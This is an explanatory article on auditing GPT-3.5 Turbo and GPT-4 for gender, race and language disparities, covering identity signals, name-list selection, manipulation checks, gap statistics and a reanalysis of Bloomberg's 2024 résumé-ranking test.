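# Auditing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for disparities by gender, race and language

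## What a disparity audit does, and the models it tested

In a disparity audit, auditors give an AI language model prompts that differ in only one feature, such as a person's name or the language of the request, and compare the outputs. If only the name differs and the average output changes, the name caused the change. From 2023 on, researchers and journalists ran many of these audits on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Some varied an identity signal, meaning anything in the prompt that indicates a person's gender or race, such as a name, a pronoun, an explicit label or a style of writing. Others kept the content of the request the same and varied its language.

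### Chat models, prompts and snapshots

A chat model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Most people type their prompts into a website such as ChatGPT, but auditors mostly use the API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A short script can send the same prompt through the API a thousand times, changing the name in it as it goes, and save every reply. Each request starts afresh, so earlier names don't affect later replies.

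The same prompt can bring different replies because the software picks each token partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At temperature 1, the software draws at those odds. At any other temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so at 0.5 the odds become about 69 to 31, and close to 0 the reply is "yes" almost every time. If one name gets "yes" 60% of the time and another 55%, an audit near temperature 0 records "yes" for both and misses the difference. If the figures are 51% and 49%, the same audit records "yes" for one and "no" for the other, so a gap of two percentage points looks like a gap of 100. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), an audit from Stanford Law School, kept the default settings to stay close to the way people use ChatGPT,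 and sent every prompt 100 times.

An auditor also has to know which version of a model produced the answers. OpenAI moved product names such as "gpt-4" to newer versions over time. A model snapshot is a dated version whose weights, the numbers that training produces, do not change. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* let developers choose from the first day between "gpt-3.5-turbo", which gave them the company's currently recommended version, and the fixed snapshot "gpt-3.5-turbo-0301". Two papers that both report results for "GPT-4" may therefore have tested different models. Salinas and colleagues specify that they tested gpt-4-1106-preview, which belongs to the later GPT-4 Turbo line.

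### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1 March 2023 and GPT-4 on 14 March, according to endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks when software is retired. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so testing it was close to testing what the public was using. GPT-4 was the stronger model. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%.

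GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were popular with auditors for fairly mundane reasons. Both accepted requests in the same format, so auditors could switch a script from one to the other by changing a single word. GPT-4 had a waiting list at first, but OpenAI offered subsidised access to researchers studying the social effects of AI. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it was opening the model to every developer with a record of successful payments. Both models were also cheap. A short question with a one-number reply uses roughly 100 tokens. Salinas and colleagues collected 168,000 replies from their main model; at launch prices, that many exchanges would have cost about $34 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and a little over $500 on GPT-4.

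Neither model still answers requests through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page on which the company announces retirements, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last snapshots of both, and endoflife.date lists both as ended on that day. By November OpenAI had dropped them from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The snapshots that appear most often under the two product names went at different times (the digits in each name are the month and day of the version):

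| Snapshot | Shutdown in OpenAI's API |
|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |

(OpenAI's page also gives the October date for gpt-4-1106-preview. On the company's forum, under the emailed *Deprecation notice*, a user objected that the API had already stopped serving it.)

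OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and other companies' cloud platforms may set their own shutdown schedules. Most auditors, though, now have only the published results and any replies the original teams saved. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Running an old script on either replacement is a new audit of a new model, so a different result would not show that the original result was wrong.

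### From résumés to prompts

The method comes from research on discrimination by people. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) notes that social scientists and government agencies have used it for at least fifty years. In the older form, researchers sent pairs of actors, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs or homes. Critics rightly objected that employers could still see differences between two actors, however carefully researchers matched them for height, dress and manner. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally play towards the expected result. And because actors are expensive, a study had few pairs, so one badly matched pair could skew its findings.

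In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used invented résumés instead of actors. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Eight more years of work experience raised the callback rate by about as much as this gap of 3.2 percentage points. Because the names were assigned at random, the quality of the applicants cannot explain the gap.

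The study also shows why an audit needs many cases. Employers treated the applicants equally for about 88% of the advertisements, mostly because they called nobody. They favoured the white-sounding names in 8.4% of cases and the Black-sounding names in 3.5%. Someone who looked at a handful of advertisements would probably have seen no gap, and might have seen the reverse, because the gap appears only in the average over many.

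Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits of their study. It measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. The names suggested race without stating it, so some employers may not have noticed. The study also covered only newspaper advertisements, and people find work in other ways.

The design suits a language model like GPT-4 because OpenAI has not published the model's inner workings, so outsiders cannot inspect them for bias. In Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Nyarko compares this to studying a human decision-maker, whose reasoning the researcher cannot see and has to infer from how decisions change.

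A model is in some ways easier to audit than an employer, because it can be given the same text under every name. An employer who received the same résumé under four names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, then asked each model for a hiring score from 1 to 5. Salinas and colleagues wrote 42 prompts asking for advice about a named person, put 40 names into each, and repeated every combination 100 times, producing 168,000 replies. They asked for prices, salaries and probabilities instead of a yes or no, because a number can show a difference too small to change a decision.

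Applying the method to language models also has limitations. The employers behind 1,300 advertisements are many separate decision-makers, so their callbacks are evidence about a labour market. Replies from one model snapshot show only how one system answers a limited set of questions, and collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise but not broader. A callback was also a real decision, whereas a model's score is advice that someone may or may not follow. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the Texas school district in the study did not use algorithms to rate applicants.

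An audit that swaps names measures only the effect of names, so a system that deleted every name before scoring would pass. That system could still treat applicants differently by race or gender based on the rest of the application. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the applications, the models could still accurately infer the applicants' race and gender from what remained.

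### One prompt, two names, fifty runs each

This example of a small audit uses invented figures to show the arithmetic. The prompt is: "We are hiring [name] as a software developer with five years of experience. What starting salary should we offer? Reply with a number only." The auditor sends it fifty times with the name Emily Walsh and fifty times with Lakisha Washington.

For Emily Walsh, 30 replies are $95,000 and 20 are $100,000, an average of $97,000. For Lakisha Washington, 40 are $95,000 and 10 are $100,000, an average of $96,000. The gap is the difference in average outcome between a group and a reference group when the prompts are otherwise identical. With Emily Walsh, the white-sounding name, as the reference, the gap is minus $1,000.

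If the auditor had sent each prompt only once, the two replies would match 56% of the time at the same odds. Lakisha Washington would get the lower figure 32% of the time and the higher one 12% of the time. Many people first encounter this subject through a screenshot of two replies side by side, which shows only one such pair. Fifty runs are much better than one, but the auditor would still need a statistical test to tell whether a $1,000 difference is more than chance would produce between two identical prompts. A real audit would also use many names per group, since a single name carries its own associations, such as class or age.

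### Three meanings of "favourable"

In the salary example, a higher number is clearly better for the applicant. Much of the confusion about these audits comes from less clear cases, because people use "favourable" to mean three different things. It can mean a better decision for the person it concerns, such as a higher salary, a loan or an interview. It can mean a more accurate, complete or useful answer for the user who asked. Or it can mean a warmer text, with more praise and friendlier wording.

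One of the prompts in *What's in a Name?* shows the difference between the first two. The user wants to buy a used bicycle from a named seller and asks how much to offer. Nyarko told Stanford HAI that GPT-4 suggested about $150 when the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 when the name sounded Black. Salinas and colleagues rightly count the lower figure as a disadvantage to the seller, but the user is the buyer. For the buyer, an opening offer of $75 may be excellent advice, or poor advice if the seller takes offence and walks away. The replies were only numbers, so they could not differ in warmth.

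A warm tone can just as easily mislead. A landlord might ask a model to decide on a rental application and write to the applicant. If the letter says how much the landlord enjoyed reading about the applicant's family, praises their references, and turns them down, a program that scores text for positive language would rate it above a curt acceptance, even though the applicant would prefer the acceptance.

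A different output is not always a worse one. Nyarko gives the example of a chatbot that offers more cautious investment advice to customers with Black-sounding names. Those customers have less money on average, and caution suits people with less money, so the advice might serve many of them well, but it would misjudge the wealthy ones. Nyarko thinks a company should use names this way only after a deliberate decision, never as an accident of training. An audit can measure the difference in advice, but the auditor needs a standard for good advice to call one version better.

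The claim that English prompts receive more favourable outputs than prompts in other languages has the same ambiguity. It may mean that the model answers more questions correctly in English, that it recommends a higher salary for the same job applicant when the prompt is in English rather than Spanish, or that its English replies are kinder. The claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another, so evidence for one doesn't establish the others. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published scores on a multiple-choice exam machine-translated into other languages. Those scores measure how accurately the model answers questions. A model could score lower on that exam in Welsh than in English and still recommend the same salary for the same applicant in both languages.

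## Signalling gender and race in a prompt

The names Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington were the only signals of race in the prompts. An auditor who instead wrote "a Black woman", or replaced the name with a hobby, might have found a different gap. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, measured how much this choice matters. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or African-American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, one signal favoured Black users while another favoured white users, by more than chance would explain. In 32% of cases, an auditor using only one signal would have found a different direction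 for the gap than the majority of signals showed.

### First names and full names

Auditors mostly use names to signal gender and race because real prompts often contain them and they are easy to swap. But a first name is a fairly weak signal of race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with various names. For first names that mostly belong to the children of Black mothers, respondents answered "Black" 75% of the time. Adding a surname common among Black Americans, such as Washington, raised the figure to 82.5%, and adding a typically white surname lowered it to 66.5%. A full name is therefore a stronger signal than a first name alone, provided both parts are associated with the same race.

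When a name fails to signal gender or race, the measured gap shrinks towards zero, which looks like equal treatment. Gaddis describes three studies of employers that examined similar questions at about the same time, in many of the same cities, but had quite different results on race. One, which paired generic or typically white first names with Black surnames, found no discrimination. The studies differed in other ways too, so the names are only a possible explanation.

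Only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people, so auditors reuse the same few. In the audit by Salinas and colleagues, every Black-sounding name ends in Washington and every white-sounding name ends in Becker. The measured racial gap therefore includes anything GPT-4 associates with the word "Washington" itself.

Distinctive names also cover only part of a group. Of the Black children born in New York state between 1994 and 2012, 18.9% had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. An audit based on such names gives little evidence of how a model treats the rest of the group.

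Most English first names signal gender clearly, but none signals that someone is non-binary. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) chose ambiguous names for the non-binary group, then relabelled it "unisex" because many men and women have such names too.

### Pronouns, labels and indirect markers

Pronouns and titles signal gender well in a text about a third person, where "she" or "Mr." would appear anyway. They don't signal race, and they are little use when users write about themselves as "I". They can also clash with other details in the text. In *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues describe editing real job applications to avoid such clashes. They matched pronouns and titles to the new name, removed mentions of husbands, wives and parenthood, and replaced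 each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, because a women's college or a historically Black one would have signalled the original applicant's gender or race. If an auditor misses such a clue, the model may contradict the intended gender or race when asked about it.

An explicit label, such as "the user is a Black woman", identifies the group unambiguously. It is also the least natural signal, as few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Weeber and colleagues compared six kinds of signal across seven models and found that highly explicit ones produced larger differences between groups than subtler ones. But labels can also hide differences. Salinas and colleagues chose names partly because GPT-4, when told a person's race, often refused to answer or gave a reply that ignored the rest of the prompt. The auditor then sees more refusals, or the same number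 for everyone. If the auditor discards the refusals and reports "no gap", that result reflects the model's caution about the word "Black".

Indirect markers include hobbies, languages spoken and volunteering. They are realistic, and they stay in a document after someone deletes the name. However, they also convey information other than gender or race. Membership of a robotics club may suggest a man, but it also suggests an interest in technology, which an employer can reasonably value. If that interest explains the gap in a model's responses, the gap should be large for engineering jobs and small for jobs where robotics is irrelevant, so an auditor who uses such markers needs to test several kinds of job.

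### Where name lists come from

Auditors build name lists from three kinds of source. Birth records show how many mothers of each race chose a name; New York's also show the mothers' education. Voter files list adults, and North Carolina's public file gives their race, gender and age. Surveys such as the one by Gaddis record the race people associate with a name. This can differ from the race of the people who have the name.

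Gaebler and colleagues drew 100,000 first and last names from the North Carolina file. They trained a statistical model to estimate the probability of each combination of race and gender from a person's full name, and kept the twenty highest-ranking names for each combination. Using real full names avoided implausible pairings, such as a Korean first name with a Vietnamese surname. Weeber and colleagues used the same state's file but applied a simpler rule, accepting a name for a group if at least 90% of people with that name belonged to the group.

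A name that clearly signals race may also signal class. In the New York records, about 92% of both the DaQuans and the Jabaris have Black mothers, but 57% of the Jabaris' mothers had been to college, compared with 13% of the DaQuans'. Gaddis found that respondents recognised 92% of the Black names typical of the least educated mothers and only 60% of those typical of the most educated. An auditor who picks the best-recognised names will therefore tend to pick Black names that suggest a poorer family. Salinas and colleagues took the 40 best-recognised names from this survey, so part of the racial gap they found may be due to class.

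Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, confirmed the link with 11,530 respondents, who on average expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names. When the researchers stated the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class, though the difference was much smaller for an Ivy League degree. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on the résumés in their study. Both findings can be right, because people may associate a name with poverty but not act on that association when they have a full résumé.

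A company that wants to know whether customers called Lakisha get worse advice can count the whole gap, whatever causes it, but someone who claims that the model reacts to race itself has to rule out class as the cause first.

Names also suggest age, religion and immigration. Tonneau and colleagues took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender from three published sources. One list of white men includes Avrohom and Yitzchok, which suggest an Orthodox Jewish family, and Kacper and Patryk, which suggest a Polish one. The matching list of Black men includes Mamadou, a West African name. Ranking names by how exclusively one race uses them tends to select names like these, because the most exclusive names are often those of a small community within the race. An auditor who compared Hattie, from one of the Black lists, with Oakleigh, from one of the white ones,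 would probably also be comparing an old woman with a child.

A list of names made for one country may not work in another. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, that South Indian names often indicate caste, and that many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

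### Why one name per group is not enough

Salinas and colleagues left the name "Denzel Washington" off their list because the model might have answered about the actor. In an invented example of the problem, an auditor asks, "What should we pay [name] to speak at our company dinner?", using five white-sounding names and five Black-sounding names, including Denzel Washington. The average answer is $52,000 for Denzel Washington and $2,000 for each of the other nine names. The average for the Black-sounding names is then $12,000, and the audit reports a gap of $10,000 in favour of Black speakers that comes entirely from one name.

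Repeating the prompts a thousand times per name would only make the $10,000 look more certain. With twenty names per group, the actor's name would still add $2,500 to the average, but it would stand out in a list of results by name. That list is worth printing in any audit, since most names that skew results are less famous than this one. Gaebler and colleagues checked for the problem by letting each name have its own effect in the statistical analysis, on top of the effects of race and gender. The effects of individual names were small, and the estimated gaps barely changed.

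### The manipulation check

Before measuring how a model treats people, an auditor can ask it which gender and race it infers from the prompt. Social scientists call this a manipulation check. The question belongs in a separate request so that it can't influence the answers being audited.

Gaebler and colleagues showed eleven models the altered job applications and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly named the race and gender that the alterations were meant to signal. Claude 2 and the two Mistral models often gave no usable answer, but the usable answers they did give also closely matched the intended race and gender.

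Tonneau and colleagues got very different results with GPT-5.2. It identified users as Black in 99.3% of prompts with an explicit label, but in only 9 to 36% of prompts with a Black-sounding name, depending on the list, and in under 2% of prompts with an earlier conversation by a Black user. They used first names without surnames and offered "Unknown" as an answer, which probably explains much of the difference. Auditors should offer that option, because a model that has to guess may name a race that played no part in its advice. The study also found only small average gaps between Black and white names. With recognition this low, this may mean either that the model treats the groups equally or that it mostly did not associate the names with a race.

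The check can also miss disparities. OLMo-2, another model in the study, never identified a user as Black from African-American English, yet the dialect shifted its average outcomes by 4 to 8%. A model can react to the form of a text without connecting it to a group, so the audit is still worth running if the model fails the check.

### Résumés without names

Many employers try to prevent discrimination by deleting names from résumés before a person or model reads them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested the signals of gender and ethnicity that remain. The researchers collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore and had a model write a résumé without a name for each one. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each combination of two genders and four ethnic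 groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and, in the study's term, Caucasian). One version for a Chinese man lists Mandarin, a robotics club, repairing electronics as a volunteer, and building computers. One for a Malay woman lists Malay, traditional dance, teaching dance to children, and performing at weddings. The researchers gave all 4,100 résumés, including the originals, to 18 models, among them GPT-5.2 but neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 Turbo.

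In the manipulation check, the models tested identified ethnicity with scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, but inferred gender mainly from the activities and hobbies.

In one test, each model chose between a résumé with the added section and the original without it, in both orders. Ties counted as half a win. The table gives the average win rates when the models did not have to explain their choice:

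| Type of occupation | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male (25 jobs) | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female (25 jobs) | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced (50 jobs) | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

All the figures exceed 50%, so the models chose résumés with the extra section more often than not, whatever it contained. The Chinese versions came first and the Caucasian ones second in every type of job, so robotics clubs and similar activities probably don't explain the whole order. In a second test, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, whereas in the head-to-head test they did so only among the Chinese and Caucasian versions. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps.

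The researchers then removed everything from the added section except the "Languages" line and repeated the head-to-head test with four smaller models on 98 of the jobs. The versions with Mandarin won most often with all four models. With GPT-5 mini, they beat the original 89.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the language group that won least often. With Mistral Small, the difference was only 0.8 percentage points.

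However, a language is also a skill. The researchers excluded advertisements that required one, but Mandarin is plausibly useful at work in a country where 74% of residents are Chinese, and a human recruiter might also give it some credit. The number of languages cannot explain the result, since the Caucasian versions listed two besides English and most of the Chinese ones listed only Mandarin. The test establishes that one line can change the outcome, but whether the change is unfair depends on the job.

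Tan and colleagues also chose stereotypical markers, and usually combined four that signalled the same group. Their figures therefore measure how large the gaps can get when the signals are strong, and real résumés would probably show smaller gaps.

Deleting names is still worthwhile where the reader doesn't need them, because it prevents them from affecting the model's output. But Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from real applications did little to change the relative rates at which each group would have advanced based on GPT-3.5's scores. Deleting languages and hobbies as well would remove more of the signal, but also information that applicants have good reason to include. An employer who anonymises résumés should test the anonymised version by varying the remaining fields.

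### Choosing signals for a loan assistant

Suppose an American bank uses a model to read loan applications and recommend an amount. An auditor wants to compare the amounts recommended for Black and white applicants, and for women and men. The form has fields for title, full name, income, occupation and the purpose of the loan, but none for race.

She uses full names as her main signal because the name is the only field that regularly indicates race. She takes twenty names for each of the four groups from a voter file, all from people born in the 1980s to keep age constant. Half of the Black first names are ones college-educated mothers often choose, such as Jabari. She uses several surnames per group, drops celebrities and names with a strong religious association, and matches the title to the name. Every application states the same income and occupation, which makes the model less likely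 to infer class.

In separate requests, she asks the model for each applicant's gender and race, with "cannot tell" as an option. It recognises 18 of the 20 Black women but only 11 of the 20 Black men. She reports the gap for all names and again for only the recognised ones. The first figure measures how the bank's customers with such names fare, while the second comes closer to measuring what the model does when it detects race.

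She also runs a small side test with explicit labels. No real application would contain one, so she keeps the result out of the main figure, but if labels produce a gap and names do not, she will suspect that the names were too weak a signal. She leaves out hobbies because the form doesn't ask for them. The loan purpose field is free text, though, and an applicant might mention a church or a trip to see relatives abroad. If the bank decides to hide names from the model, she will vary that field next.

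## Measuring a gap and telling it from chance

Once the loan auditor has collected the model's replies, she has to calculate the gap between groups and decide whether chance alone could have produced it. The right formula depends on whether the model gave amounts, scores or yes/no decisions.

### Four ways to express a gap

For amounts, the simplest measure is the difference in means:

gap = average for the group − average for the reference group

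In the earlier salary example, this was $96,000 − $97,000 = −$1,000. A gap in dollars is easy to judge, but an auditor can't compare it with a gap on a five-point hiring score. To do that, she divides each gap by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual values typically lie from their average:

standardised difference = gap / standard deviation

The standard deviation of the replies was about $2,450 for Emily Walsh and $2,000 for Lakisha Washington. The average of the two is about $2,200, so the standardised difference is −1,000 / 2,200, or about −0.45. That looks large partly because every reply concerned the same job and the same experience, so the replies varied little. Dividing by the spread of salaries across many different applicants, say $10,000, would make the same gap −0.1. Anyone comparing two papers should check which standard deviation each one used.

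For decisions such as who gets an interview, American employers and regulators often use a ratio:

selection ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 67 / 90, or 0.74. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it comes from small numbers.

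The rule may soon be withdrawn. It is part of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines, and in June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The EEOC then sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported a planned effective date of January 2027. A lawyer told the human-resources association SHRM that the opinion did not change the statute or the regulations, and that private plaintiffs could still sue. Auditors can still calculate the ratio if the rule is withdrawn.

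The ratio depends on the score an employer requires to pass. Gaebler and colleagues applied different cut-offs to GPT-3.5's scores for the real, unaltered teaching applications. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants when only a score of 5 passed, worse when 4 was enough, and about equally well when 3 was enough. The estimates at the higher cut-offs were imprecise.

For yes/no answers, many statisticians prefer the difference in log-odds. If p is the group's rate of "yes", q is the reference group's rate and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

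difference in log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

With invented approval rates, the measures compare as follows:

| Group | Reference group | Difference | Selection ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | −1 point | 0.67 | −0.42 |
| 50% | 60% | −10 points | 0.83 | −0.41 |
| 97% | 98% | −1 point | 0.99 | −0.42 |

Only the 2% rate fails the four-fifths rule. Approval rates of 97% and 98% look almost equal, but the bank rejects 3% of the first group and 2% of the second, so applicants in the first group are 50% more likely to be rejected. The log-odds measure gives the same size of gap whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections. But few readers have a sense of how large −0.42 is, so a report should give the percentages too.

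Log-odds also make the effect of temperature easy to calculate. When a model chooses between only "yes" and "no", temperature T divides the log-odds by T. The log-odds gap for a given model is therefore twice as large at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 1.

### The noise floor and the smallest gap an audit can find

The noise floor is how much outputs differ when an auditor sends the same prompt again. She can measure it by sending the Emily Walsh prompt in two batches of fifty and comparing the batches as if they were two groups. Since the replies for that name have a standard deviation of about $2,450, the averages of the two batches would be within about $960 of each other 95% of the time. The $1,000 gap between Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington is just outside that range.

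The same calculation usually appears as a standard error, which is how far a measured gap would typically stray from the true one if the auditor repeated the whole audit. For two averages, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ replies:

standard error = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

The standard error of the gap is about $490 for two batches of Emily Walsh replies, and about $450 for Emily Walsh against Lakisha Washington, whose replies vary less. A measured gap falls within about two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) of the true gap 95% of the time, so the true gap between these two names probably lies between −$1,880 and −$120. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the names made no difference. Here it is about 0.03. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

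Rewording a prompt can also change the result, and a gap that appears under one wording but not another is much less convincing. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their instructions into another language and back, which changed "teacher" to "educator" and "fit" to "suitability". Across four such versions, the gaps varied only slightly more than estimation error would explain.

Before starting, an auditor should work out the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true gap the audit would probably find. It is about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% threshold. With fifty runs for each of the two names, an audit can reliably detect only gaps of about $1,250 or more, so the audit in the example was a little lucky to find one of $1,000. For yes/no answers near 50%, an audit with a thousand independent answers per group can reliably detect a gap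 of about 6 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 39,000 answers per group. A small audit that reports "no significant difference" may have had little chance of detecting a real gap.

### Count names and cases, not runs

Sending the same prompt thousands more times is the easiest way to shrink the standard error, but 10,000 runs with one name are evidence about that name only. To learn about hiring in general, an auditor needs many names, jobs and résumés.

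Suppose the true average salary differs from name to name within each group, with a standard deviation B of $1,000, and repeated runs of one name vary with a standard deviation W of $2,200. With k names per group and n runs per name:

standard error of the gap = √(2 × (B² / k + W² / (k × n)))

| Names per group | Runs per name | Total runs per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,415 |
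| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | $331 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | $342 |

Running a hundred names once each gives a far better estimate for the group than running one name 10,000 times, and it takes a hundredth as many runs. An auditor who treated the 10,000 runs as independent evidence about the group would calculate a standard error of only $31 and be far too confident in the estimate.

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 applications. The resulting 6,408 files amount to only 801 independent cases, because if a model rates one applicant's lesson plans highly, all eight versions benefit. The researchers therefore clustered their standard errors by original application, which means they allowed for correlation among the eight versions when they calculated the uncertainty.

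### Bloomberg's test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known test of these two models came from the news organisation Bloomberg in 2024. The reporters were Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, according to FlowingData (2024), a site about statistics and data graphics. They published the names, résumés, code and results from the test as *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (Bloomberg, 2024).

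The reporters used North Carolina voter records and census data to choose 800 names, 100 for each combination of two genders and four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). For each of four real job advertisements from Fortune 500 companies, they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés, then edited them to have the same education, years of experience and last job title. They randomly assigned the résumés one name from each of the eight combinations, shuffled the order and asked the model to rank the candidates. They repeated this 1,000 times for each job.

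If names made no difference, each group would come first in one ranking out of eight, or about 125 times in 1,000. The standard error of that count is:

√(1,000 × 1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 10.5

With a fair ranker, a given group would therefore get between about 105 and 145 first places in 95% of such tests. But with eight groups, there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one falls outside this range. Dividing the 5% threshold by eight widens the range to about 97 to 153, and all eight groups would then fall inside it about 95% of the time.

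The reporters wrote that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups to an extent that "would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination". If they meant the four-fifths rule, failing it is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. In 1,000 random rankings of eight groups, the luckiest group would typically come first about 141 times and the unluckiest about 109 times. That ratio is 0.77, below the rule's threshold of 0.8, so a model that ignored names would fail more often than not. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) found that the rule also often signalled adverse impact in simulations of ordinary hiring where the groups did not truly differ.

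Aline Lerner of interviewing.io made the more general objection that Bloomberg had not tested for statistical significance. Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, took the published counts and ran a chi-squared test on each job. This test adds up, over the eight groups, the squared difference between the actual and expected count, divided by the expected count:

chi-squared = sum of (actual − 125)² / 125

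With eight groups, a total above about 14.1 gives a p-value below 0.05. The table lists Lerner's p-values beside the findings Bloomberg reported for "GPT". Bloomberg reported some of those findings in its Online News Association award entry, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*.

| Job | Bloomberg's finding | p-value, GPT-3.5 | p-value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | Black names least often first; Asian women first more than twice as often as Black men | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
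| HR specialist | Men seldom first; Hispanic women first nearly twice as often as each group of men | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Software engineer | Black women first only 11% of the time | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Retail manager | Men seldom first | 0.22 | 0.67 |

(For GPT-4 and the software engineer, Lerner's text gives 0.24 instead of 0.17. Neither is significant.)

Running eight tests also calls for a correction, because eight comparisons with no real gap would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625 here. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 1/8 of 0.05, the next with 2/8 of 0.05 and so on, and counts as significant every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the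 expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. Under either correction, only GPT-3.5's results for the financial analyst and the HR specialist remain significant.

So Bloomberg was right about GPT-3.5 in those two jobs. Lerner's opening claim that the data contain "no evidence of racial bias" contradicts Lerner's own table, which marks GPT-3.5 as biased in both. But Lerner was right that Bloomberg needed a significance test, and right to doubt the finding about software engineers. If the rankings were random, at least one group would come first in 11% or fewer of them about half the time. Bloomberg also reported bias by GPT-4 in every job except retail manager, but these p-values don't support that.

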